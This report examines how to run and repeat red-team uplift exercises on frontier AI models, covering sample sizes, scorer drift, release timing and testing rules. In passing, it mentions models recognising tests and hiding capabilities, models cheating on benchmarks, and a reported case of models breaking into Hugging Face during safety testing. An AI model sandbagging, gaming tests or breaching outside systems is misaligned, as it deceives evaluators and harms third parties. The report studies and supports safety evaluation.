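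The small biology trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that one person can decide such a comparison. Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan, ten using Reflection's model Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

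Reflection called the result evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but only two people in one group and one in the other scored above zero. The trial also could not show whether either model gives novices material help, because it had no group that used only internet search. Comparing two models shows at best which one is more helpful, and both could be far more helpful than search or no better than it.

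When an exercise finds no harm, the strength of that evidence also depends on how likely the exercise was to find harm in a dangerous model. Suppose an exercise finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One run that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If the scorers are so strict that the exercise finds harm in 85% of safe models, and still in 90% of dangerous ones, five runs that all find nothing are only about 7.6 times as likely with a safe model. Kaur made up these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a multi-specialist exercise.

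Organisers could estimate the first rate by running the exercise on a model they already know is dangerous, which medical researchers call a positive control. If the teams find nothing there either, their failure to find anything in the new model means little. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. A model that recognises a test and hides what it can do would also make a null result less convincing.

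### What changes between runs

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues provide the best account of what goes wrong when researchers try to keep a study consistent. Ella Guest, who co-wrote the RAND study, also worked on the interviews. The 16 interviewees discussed studies with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss solutions that developers use privately.

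Models can change during a study without notice. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity experiment found that a model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change reaches every participant at the same moment, the comparison with the control group is still fair, although it measures the effect of a changing model. If the teams play in different weeks, some face a different model. This problem is especially likely in a joint exercise, because specialists from several fields are rarely free at the same time and organisers may have to spread the sessions over months.

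Participants also get better at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company said that a complete beginner might show little uplift today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning the tools. A rerun with the same model could therefore give a higher result. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users can do now with how well they might do a few years after a model's release. Safety decisions usually depend on what users will be able to do later, which an exercise doesn't measure.

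The control group changes as well. Many everyday tools now include AI features, so an "internet only" group in 2026 differs from one in 2023 unless organisers block those features. If each new study compares its model with the latest tools, uplift could appear small every year while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

Adding a model later is also hard, because the researchers need new participants. One interviewee described reviewers who ask why a study did not include some other model, as if the study were a benchmark.

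Comparing different studies is a poor substitute for repeating one. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported no significant uplift from a planning exercise in which teams of two worked through six-hour scenarios. Meta had run a preliminary study to check that its sample would be large enough. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported large gains when novices could work with several models for up to 13 hours. Their performance rose roughly fourfold on one test about human pathogens, and they did better than experts on several tests.

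Models improved between 2023 and 2026, but these results don't establish that they became dangerous. The later study used computer-based test questions instead of complete plans, so nobody can tell how much of the change in results came from the models and how much from the tasks. The Amazon study found no material uplift in biological planning in 2026. Gupta and colleagues say that existing studies are hard to compare because they define non-experts differently and use different baselines and rubrics.

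### When people will not work without AI

A control group is only useful if its members do the same work as everyone else. METR (2026) found this increasingly hard to arrange with programmers. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

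This time, the ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

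The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have saved the most time, so METR believes the true benefit was larger than it measured. The experiment measured the benefit less accurately as the tools became more useful, and METR now considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect.

Red-team organisers set the tasks themselves, so players can't withhold any. But a specialist who relies on AI may turn down an exercise with a 50% chance of having to work without it for seven weeks, or may drop out after assignment. Others may secretly use a chatbot. METR is considering shorter, more intensive sessions and higher pay, both of which could also help a red-team exercise. Shorter sessions give people less reason to cheat but leave less time for the long planning that RAND wanted to observe.

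### Losing the scorers

Even if organisers keep the model and find similar players, they may not be able to get the same experts back. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a test of AI on European business decisions. The test is only loosely comparable to a red-team exercise, but both rely on experts to judge long written answers. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions and spent more than 4,000 hours grading answers from six models.

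Two experts graded each answer, and they often disagreed. The correlation between their scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.29 on a general rubric and 0.52 on a checklist written for each question. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that another group of experts would produce different numbers. They also expect that as they lose access to the original experts, it will become infeasible to add newer models without repeating the whole study. At the experts' rate of about five hours for six answers, grading one more model would take them almost 700 hours.

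The ranking of the models was much more stable than the individual scores. The ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient ranked the models in almost the same order, although the harshest group could not clearly separate the top two. This suggests that a panel can compare models fairly well if it sees all of them together. If one panel gives last year's model a 4 and a new panel gives this year's model a 5, the difference may come only from the change of panel. A red-team exercise with only a few plans also can't average out disagreements the way a 413-question test can.

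### How to link one run to the next

The most direct remedy is to keep a snapshot of the old model and test it again beside the new one. If teams do better with the old model than they did last year, the improvement must come from the players, the scorers, the internet or chance. Testing both models in the same run also requires only about 126 teams in total to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Detecting an equal change by measuring uplift in two separate runs, each with its own control group, would take about 500, because the random errors of both runs add up.

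Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study and label every change. A fixed version has to include the instructions, filters and search tools around the model, since a change in any of them can affect the result. A developer may not want to keep an old model running for years, so an open-weight model is a safer fixed reference. Organisers can store their own copy, which no company can alter or withdraw. If the model is already known to give dangerous help, it can also serve as the positive control.

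Organisers can write several scenarios at the start and keep some in reserve. Once players have seen a scenario, they can't approach it fresh, and details may reach other players or the developer. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such test material under controlled access, and some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted a consortium to share the cost of common tasks.

Scenarios differ in difficulty. In the RAND study, the three main teams on scenario 1 averaged 2.7 points, and those on scenario 2 averaged 4.2. If an organiser had used scenario 1 one year and scenario 2 the next, the average score would have risen by 1.5 points with no change in the models. An organiser could roughly estimate the difference in difficulty by using one old and one new scenario in each run and assigning teams to them at random. With four teams, though, each scenario would have only two,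 which is too few to measure the difference well.

Mouton and colleagues argue that real attackers are creative and often do what nobody predicted, so a fixed set of scenarios may prepare people only for the threats it covers. They are probably right about the search for new dangers, but it is hard to tell whether risk has grown if the results can't be compared with those of the last exercise. An organiser could keep one scenario constant for comparison and let the designers change the others freely.

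Keeping at least one scorer in each field from one run to the next helps organisers tell a change in the plans from a change in judgement. The returning expert scores the same plans as the newcomers. If the returning chemist gives a set of plans an average of 3 and the new one gives them 4, the organisers know that the newcomer is more generous. With two scorers per field, however, the comparison between runs depends on one person, who may leave or become stricter with experience. A retainer would make that person more likely to return.

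If nobody from the last panel returns, organisers can mix some plans from the last run with the new ones, without telling the scorers which are which. If the new panel rates the old plans half a point higher than the last panel did, the organisers can subtract half a point from its scores for the new plans. The scoring method also has to stay the same. RAND suggests saving time by discussing only plans with large disagreements, but discussion lowered RAND's scores by more than half a point on average, so a run without it could look more alarming for that reason alone.

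More anchors make the correction more precise. Suppose that, apart from any general shift, the two panels' scores for the same plan typically differ by a point. Twenty old plans used as anchors would then show the shift to within about 0.4 points, but four would show it only to within a point or more. In the invented three-field exercise, each plan needs at least nine readings, so 20 anchors would add at least 180 readings to the minimum of 36 for the four new plans.

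Anchors also need to cover the whole scale. RAND's 15 plans scored between 1.25 and 5.24, so re-scoring them could not show how a new panel would use scores of 7 to 9, where the most dangerous plans would be. An expert may also have good reason to give an old plan a lower score than before, for example because the police have since learned to spot the purchases it relies on. Treating that drop as stricter scoring and correcting for it would make the new plans look more dangerous than they are.

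## Can exercises keep pace with model releases?

Large exercises cannot keep pace with model releases. Developers usually release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, while players in a large exercise can need seven or eight weeks and scorers even longer. Regular exercises can still guide decisions about models whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release, but they may come too late for models that anyone can download.

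### Two clocks

Four new frontier models launched while Active Site was running its trial with novices, according to Luca Righetti of METR. The sessions lasted eight weeks, so a new model came out about every two weeks. Joint exercises draw on the same small pool of specialists whichever company made the model, so organisers have to plan for the whole industry's releases, even if no single developer releases models that quickly.

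The summer of 2026 was also busy. In May, the leading models included GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, according to Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes several changes that followed:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 debuts |
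| 21 July | Google announces 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| By 4 August | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back with stronger security |

If teams had started on 1 June with a model released in May and taken seven weeks, as RAND's planning teams did in 2023, they would have finished on 20 July. By then GPT-5.6 had been out for eleven days, and scoring of the plans would not yet have started.

Before a new model exists, organisers can write the scenario, recruit people and run a pilot on an older model, so the results start to go out of date only when they freeze a snapshot of the new model for the players. The Naval War College schedules almost a year for a large game, but only two months of that come after the game. A team on that schedule could report on a model little more than two months old, provided the designers didn't need to study the new model first.

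Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They said they often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Their accounts don't include figures for particular developers, but they match Righetti's description of the usual gap before release.

Usage limits matter most for automated tests, which can send thousands of prompts in an hour. People work much more slowly, so a joint exercise would probably run out of time long before it reached its token limit.

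Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short because developers give access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, so it is hard for them to ask for another month. If Chan is right, developers could narrow the gap by giving testers access earlier.

### How quickly results age

METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the growth over t months is:

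**growth = 2^(t/3.6)**

The table applies the formula to some durations from earlier sections. The 19-week figure is the upper estimate for the busiest panel in the Amazon study, assuming each expert scored plans for five hours a week.

| Age of the model snapshot | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Active Site's laboratory sessions | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 19 weeks | Scoring by the busiest Amazon panel | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
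| 6 months | A twice-yearly exercise | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | A yearly exercise | 3.3 | 10 times |

These figures come mostly from software tasks, so they are a better guide to the cyber part of a joint exercise than to the biology or nuclear engineering parts. A model that can handle coding tasks ten times as long doesn't necessarily give a novice ten times as much help in a laboratory.

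Even for software, the measurements are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the measure, used 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for one model, Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap of about four months' growth at the current rate. The trend also depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The doubling time was about seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that slower rate a year-old result would be behind by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10.

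Progress also appears to have sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a six-month-old result is as out of date as a year-old one used to be. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

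Academic papers often test models that are already behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Most papers did not give a test date, so the gap was often calculated from an estimated date. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was only 3.52 points.

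Red-team exercises probably test models closer to the frontier than those papers did, because exercises often get a developer's newest model and many of the papers tested cheaper or older ones. Reports on exercises can still omit the test dates, however, and fewer than a fifth of the full papers gave theirs. If a report includes the date of the model snapshot, readers can judge how much has changed since.

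Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. The next model may give dangerous help that the tested model did not, whereas any dangerous help an exercise did find is probably still available from later models unless the developer has improved the safeguards. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore first repeat the exercises that found no dangerous help but came close to the danger threshold.

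### An exercise for every major release

Testing every major release gives the most direct evidence, because the result applies to the model people will use. A small change in training or safeguards can affect the result. For example, Amazon's first test could not have shown that its retrained model would stay below the radiological thresholds.

The main objection is that there aren't enough specialists. Suppose three developers each release a major model every three months, and each release gets an exercise. That makes 12 exercises a year. The invented three-field exercise described earlier needs 24 expert players, scorers and reviewers, not counting the designers, so organisers would have to fill 288 posts a year. At 40 hours per post and $150 an hour, the fees would be about $1.7 million. That is less than the price of the single Active Site trial, so fees alone would not rule out this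 schedule.

Specialists' availability would prevent organisers from running 12 exercises a year. In the earlier example, all three fields were fully staffed in only about three of the year's 26 fortnights, and each exercise would need one of those fortnights. Organisers could use the same players repeatedly only if they wrote new scenarios.

A small exercise could be quick once everything was ready. Four teams might write their plans in two days, and each scorer could read all four in another half-day, at an hour per plan. But specialists need to know their dates well in advance, and release dates move. A biologist who has kept a week free in March can't use it to test a model that the developer finishes in April. Even if the dates worked, an exercise with four teams could detect only a very large effect.

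Righetti accepts that a randomised trial for every release is probably infeasible. The case against running a joint exercise for every release is even stronger, because joint exercises cover more fields and depend on experts.

### A programme every six months

Righetti instead proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time, alongside the benchmarks that developers can run on every model. Each trial would cover several models, which costs less than testing them separately.

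The trials would show how far to trust the benchmarks. Organisers would run the benchmark on the same models that people used in the trials, then check whether the models with higher scores helped people more. If they did, a developer could use the benchmark score of a model released between trials to estimate how much it would help people. If scores rose from one trial to the next but people did no better, a high score would be a poor sign of danger.

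This is the most practical proposal for closed models, because organisers can book experts and secure rooms for fixed dates without knowing model release dates.

However, the benchmark may be least reliable for the models that matter most, because a new model that scores higher than any in the last trial is outside the range the organisers have checked. Evidence would also build up slowly, since with three models in each trial, organisers would have only six comparisons after a year, each with its own margin of error. A benchmark on virology alone could not replace an exercise about how virology and tradecraft combine.

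Results would also be older than "every six months" suggests. Suppose organisers freeze a set of models every six months and then need three months to play, score and report. Each result is three months old when it is published and nine months old when the next one replaces it. At METR's rate, the length of software task that models can handle would have grown by a factor of 1.8 by publication and 5.7 by replacement. Starting an exercise every four months, with each still taking three months, would reduce the maximum age to seven months.

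Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. It would keep recruiting new participants and observe them as new models come out. This would suit novices much better than specialists. If two new teams started each week, one with the latest model and one without it, organisers would have eight teams in each group after eight weeks. That is enough to detect only large differences, and the next model might be out by then. With one biologist per team, they would also need 16 biologists who had not seen the scenario before.

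### Why open weights need a different schedule

A periodic programme relies on the developer being able to act on bad results after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, restrict some users' access or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a rare directive from the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

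Anthropic could not have done the same if people had been able to download the models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone with a copy could keep using it and retrain it to remove its refusals. Righetti says the six-monthly proposal applies only where a release is meaningfully reversible. It also fails if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

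These last two conditions can also rule out closed models. If a model were released just after organisers had frozen the others, the next exercise would not begin for six months and its result would take another three. Righetti says recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a new filter took three months, the model would have been public for a year before its safeguards matched the risk. Righetti therefore urges developers to build and test safeguards before an exercise shows they need them, which would cut the year to nine months.

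People can also still use dangerous advice that a model gave before it was withdrawn. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That is reasonable for a model that gives novices slightly more help than a search engine, but harder to defend for one that might help a capable group cause mass casualties.

The whole exercise has to finish before an open-weight model's release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. The teams should test a version without refusals, since users can remove refusals later. A cheaper option is to compare the open model with an older closed one that has been through an exercise with its safeguards off. If the closed model gave no material help and the open one is weaker in every relevant field, another exercise would probably add little. If the open model is stronger in any of them, the developer should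 wait for a new test.

### Exercises after a jump in capability

Another option is to run an exercise only when a model is clearly more capable than the last one tested. Organisers would then spend scarce expert time on the models most likely to give a new result.

In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US AI Safety Institute that developers and evaluators have too few resources to test every biological AI model, such as tools for designing proteins, for every harmful capability. It suggested reviewing documents first to choose which models to test. Grounds for closer scrutiny would include the developer's claims about what a model can do, highly sensitive biological training data, and training with more than 10^23 computing operations. A government or outside body could also supply a standard set of tests, so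 that developers didn't each have to invent their own.

That advice, from December 2024, concerns specialised biological tools, but it shows how a trigger can go out of date. The center noted that the computing threshold would need regular revision because more efficient methods would let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

The size of the jump that triggers an exercise determines how often exercises take place. If the trigger were a doubling of METR's time horizon, an exercise would be due about every 3.6 months at the current rate. If it were a fourfold increase, one would be due about every seven months, close to Righetti's schedule. Organisers should measure the increase from the last model that went through a full exercise, not from the last release. Otherwise, ten releases that each improved by 15% could add up to a fourfold increase without triggering an exercise.

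The main weakness is that this approach relies on cheap tests to detect the jump. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. A model that did worse because it recognised a test might never trigger an exercise. Many models also now score so highly on routine cyber tests that the scores barely distinguish them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, called this "a crisis in benchmarking". Cisco built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

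A model's abilities could also jump in only one of the fields that an exercise combines, or only in how the model connects them. Using test results to trigger exercises therefore works best alongside a fixed schedule. Organisers could run an exercise every six months and bring the next one forward if a cheap test showed a large jump. They would still need specialists who had agreed to come at short notice, probably for a retainer.

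### Testing during training

Some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or the company's own tests. Axios reported a recent example, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

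Hobbhahn's argument is about what a model might do by itself, but a joint exercise usually tests whether outsiders could misuse it. Most outsiders can't use a model until the developer gives them access, so the risk before release comes mainly from employees or people who steal the weights. For these exercises, the main benefit of starting early is more time. Teams that began two months before the end of training could complete a seven-week planning phase more than a week before the final model was ready.

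But the teams would have tested a different model from the one released. The model might gain knowledge or learn to use new tools in the remaining weeks, and the developer might not yet have trained it to refuse dangerous requests. An early test can still show what the model knows, but not how well the finished safeguards work, so the organisers would have to repeat at least part of the exercise. If the unfinished model gave no help, that result could become useless once the model improves.

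Early access also raises security and commercial concerns, because a joint exercise would tell specialists from several organisations about an unreleased product. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators, outside staff with roughly the same access as employees, might make this easier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, had begun working with some. These evaluators would probably lack the biology or counter-terrorism expertise to run a joint exercise themselves, but they could learn that a major model was coming and warn the organisers to book specialists.

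### Making the next step wait

Developers could also slow down until testing catches up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues more generally that companies should slow the growth of capabilities to give risk prevention time to keep up.

In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially (quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). During that time, a much more capable new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", though the developer could still release it to the public. The period is a fixed length of time and does not depend on when any test ends.

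Such a wait could still help organisers. Sixty days would cover RAND's seven weeks of planning and its two-day scoring meeting, if the scenario and teams were ready on the first day. Ninety days would cover Active Site's eight weeks of sessions, with about a month left for analysis. The sessions and scoring for an exercise the size of Amazon's would probably take more than ninety days if the experts scored in their spare time.

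For a joint exercise on misuse, the main objection to the wait is that the company could still sell the model while teams were finding out whether it helped them plan an attack. Two of Amodei's other proposals are more relevant: mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and a government power to block a release that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Together they could make a developer wait for a result, though Amodei sets no length of time for either.

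Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. In the project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The forecasts are highly uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the wait would give organisers time for perhaps one or two more exercises before models reached those levels. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement, while Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

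Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for the sake of argument that the most dangerous stretch covers six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland is more positive and sees value in practising the method. But 14 days is less than a third of the time RAND gave its teams, so the wait would be of little use for large exercises.

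### What the rules require on timing

The main US rule on timing is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models before release. The framework allows access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share the model with other "trusted partners", and the public release may come later. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a developer can go ahead before the government has finished testing.

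The 30-day maximum is too short for any of the large exercises described so far. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Ninety days would have been enough for an exercise like RAND's. In 14 days, organisers could have run a few short sessions and scored a handful of plans.

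The White House said the framework was complete by its August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say when companies would start using it. The capability threshold that brings a model under the framework is classified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. CBS News reported that the government had still not published the text on 10 September.

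Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, based on people who had been briefed, that officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to their public release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time than testing during training would. The models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Experts for a joint exercise might therefore have to travel to a secure site, and arranging that could use up much of the 30 days.

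The framework excludes open models. This is a serious gap, because developers can't withdraw these models after release, so testing them beforehand matters most. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful in biology might not qualify for review.

Officials have other ways to influence timing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. In late June, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that a limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The model debuted on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became public. The government can evidently slow a release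 without a law, but organisers can't plan an exercise around last-minute requests.

Future laws may go further. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The effect on joint exercises would depend largely on whether such laws guaranteed testers a minimum time with each model. Without that guarantee, a developer could comply by offering the few days that some testers already get.

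## What do shorter and partly automated designs give up?

Testers who have a model for only a few days must leave out part of a full exercise. Shorter and partly automated designs can cut experts' time by 80% or more, but organisers give up measuring what people achieve with the model, what they could have done without it, or how the fields work together. Most of these designs are good enough to choose which models need a closer look, but they can rule out a risk only in special cases.

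### A day of discussion

The quickest way to combine several fields is to have specialists meet for a day. The organisers describe an adversary, show the group some of the model's answers, and ask where those answers would help. Nobody writes a full plan, so no panel has to score one. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, nine experts would cost $10,800 for eight hours, compared with $144,000 for the players, scorers and reviewers in the invented three-field exercise.

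A discussion lets specialists from different fields respond to each other directly, which most other shortcuts don't allow. For example, a former investigator can immediately point out that a purchase the biologist considers routine would alert the police.

However, nobody watches people use the model, so the group has to predict what an adversary would do with it. Such predictions can be far off. Forecasters expected about five times as many novices to complete Active Site's tasks with AI as actually did.

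No published study appears to have compared a one-day discussion with a full exercise on the same model, so it is unclear how often their results would agree. The discussion is probably most useful as preparation for a full exercise, because the group can find the steps where one field depends on another and work out which specialists are needed. If each expert writes down an estimate before the discussion, the most senior person has less influence, and the organisers can later compare the estimates with the exercise's result.

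### Ten hours with an expert

Experts can also question the model themselves. Clarke (2026) writes in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore an entire area of misuse. Clarke leads AI safety and security at Faculty, a British AI company that tests models for developers. At ten hours each, two experts from each of three fields would need 60 hours, or $9,000 in fees. They could start as soon as they had access, without having to agree on a date.

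In ten hours, an expert can explore only a few lines of questioning in depth, and some lead nowhere. Two experts who begin with the same question may soon be discussing different things, so they cover some risks thoroughly and miss others. These differences also make it hard to compare two models, or two versions of the same model.

When Faculty tested experts with an ordinary chat window, they held a median of five conversations per session. If a model gives a dangerous answer in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent conversations is:

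**chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations, a test of five conversations has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a test of 200 has about a 98% chance. A skilled expert should do better than these figures suggest, because the expert knows which questions are more likely to produce a dangerous answer.

Without a control group, experts also can't tell whether an alarming answer adds anything to what people could find online. In the Amazon study, answers were expert-level in all four domains, but there was material uplift in only one.

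Gupta and colleagues also tried a much cheaper measure, using software to search the conversations for instructional words such as "procedure" and technical words such as "gram". In every domain, the software found both in 96% to 98% of cases, far above their 70% threshold. This confirmed that the model was giving technical instructions, but the measure could not single out the radiological domain, where those instructions made a material difference.

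### Trials with smaller tasks

A trial can keep its control group and save time by asking people to answer test questions instead of writing a plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a study of this kind with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. Five of the sets were multiple-choice, so the researchers could score them with an answer key instead of a panel of experts.

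Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes much of the variation between people that made RAND's results hard to interpret. The other 47 participants had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

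Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This result is much clearer than the one Active Site got from 153 people, but it comes from test questions rather than laboratory work. Active Site's participants used models from the same period, which made them only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical laboratory task, with a range that included no benefit. A novice who can find the right answer with AI may still be unable to keep cells alive, so organisers who ran only the test questions could badly overestimate the practical danger.

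The study also had problems that a longer trial would share. A new model came out halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. Some participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped using one benchmark early. They recorded every use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. Only ten people answered most of the question sets, so the result is better evidence about the questions than about novices in general.

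METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of an even lighter design. METR randomly assigned people one of two models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same AI training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

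Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so METR avoided the problem of people who refuse to work without one. But like the Beam trial, the pilot measures only how much more one model helps than the other. The task was also unusually easy to score, because a computer can time a script. Experts would still need to read eight-hour plans that combined biology and tradecraft.

### Testing each step separately

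Organisers can split a scenario into steps and have specialists in each field test their own. For example, biologists can work in March and investigators in May, and nobody has to see the whole plan. The organisers then combine the results of the steps to estimate how often a complete plan would succeed.

The usual way to estimate the share of teams that would pass every step is to multiply the pass rates for the separate steps. If half the teams pass each of three steps, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The estimate is correct only if passing one step makes a team no more or less likely to pass the others. If the same teams pass all three steps, the true figure is 50%, four times as high. The table shows how eight teams, A to H, could produce the same pass rates on the separate steps but very different rates of passing all three.

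| Pattern | Pass step 1 | Pass step 2 | Pass step 3 | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | A, B, C, D | A, B, E, F | A, C, E, G | A (12.5%) |
| The same teams pass every step | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D (50%) |
| Every team fails at least one step | A, B, C, D | A, B, E, F | C, D, E, F | None (0%) |

In each row, four of the eight teams pass each step, so testing the steps separately would give the same pass rates for all three patterns. Only a joint run, in which the same team attempts every step, shows whether teams that pass one step also tend to pass the others.

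The second pattern is probably closer to reality than the third. A careful, well-funded group is likely to do better at every step, so multiplying would understate the risk. An AI model could strengthen the link between steps if a team that has learned to use it well benefits at each one.

The measured uplift also depends on how closely success at one step is linked to success at the others. Suppose a plan has three steps and a model raises the success rate of each from 50% to 60%. If the steps are independent, overall success rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, a relative increase of 73%. If the same teams pass every step, it rises from 50% to 60%, a relative increase of 20%. Organisers who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate how often plans succeed and overestimate the model's proportional effect.

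The problem is worst when the steps are hard. If teams pass each of three steps 90% of the time, the rate of passing all three is 73% if the steps are independent and at most 90% if they are linked. If teams pass each step 10% of the time, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and it could be even lower if success at one step makes failure at another more likely.

Testing each step separately can estimate the overall success rate more precisely. With 24 specialists and three steps, organisers can form eight joint teams of three or have eight people attempt each step alone. If the steps are independent and half the attempts at each succeed, the typical error is about 8 percentage points for the split test and 12 for the joint run. But if the teams that pass one step would pass all three, the split test underestimates the success rate by 37.5 points, and adding more people would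 not correct this.

Testing each step separately can sometimes rule out a complete plan, because a plan cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. If almost nobody can do one step even with the model, the other steps matter much less. Organisers would need at least 59 attempts, all failures, to be 95% confident that the step's success rate is below 5%. They would also have to assume that specialists from other fields could not make the step easier, for instance by finding a way around it.

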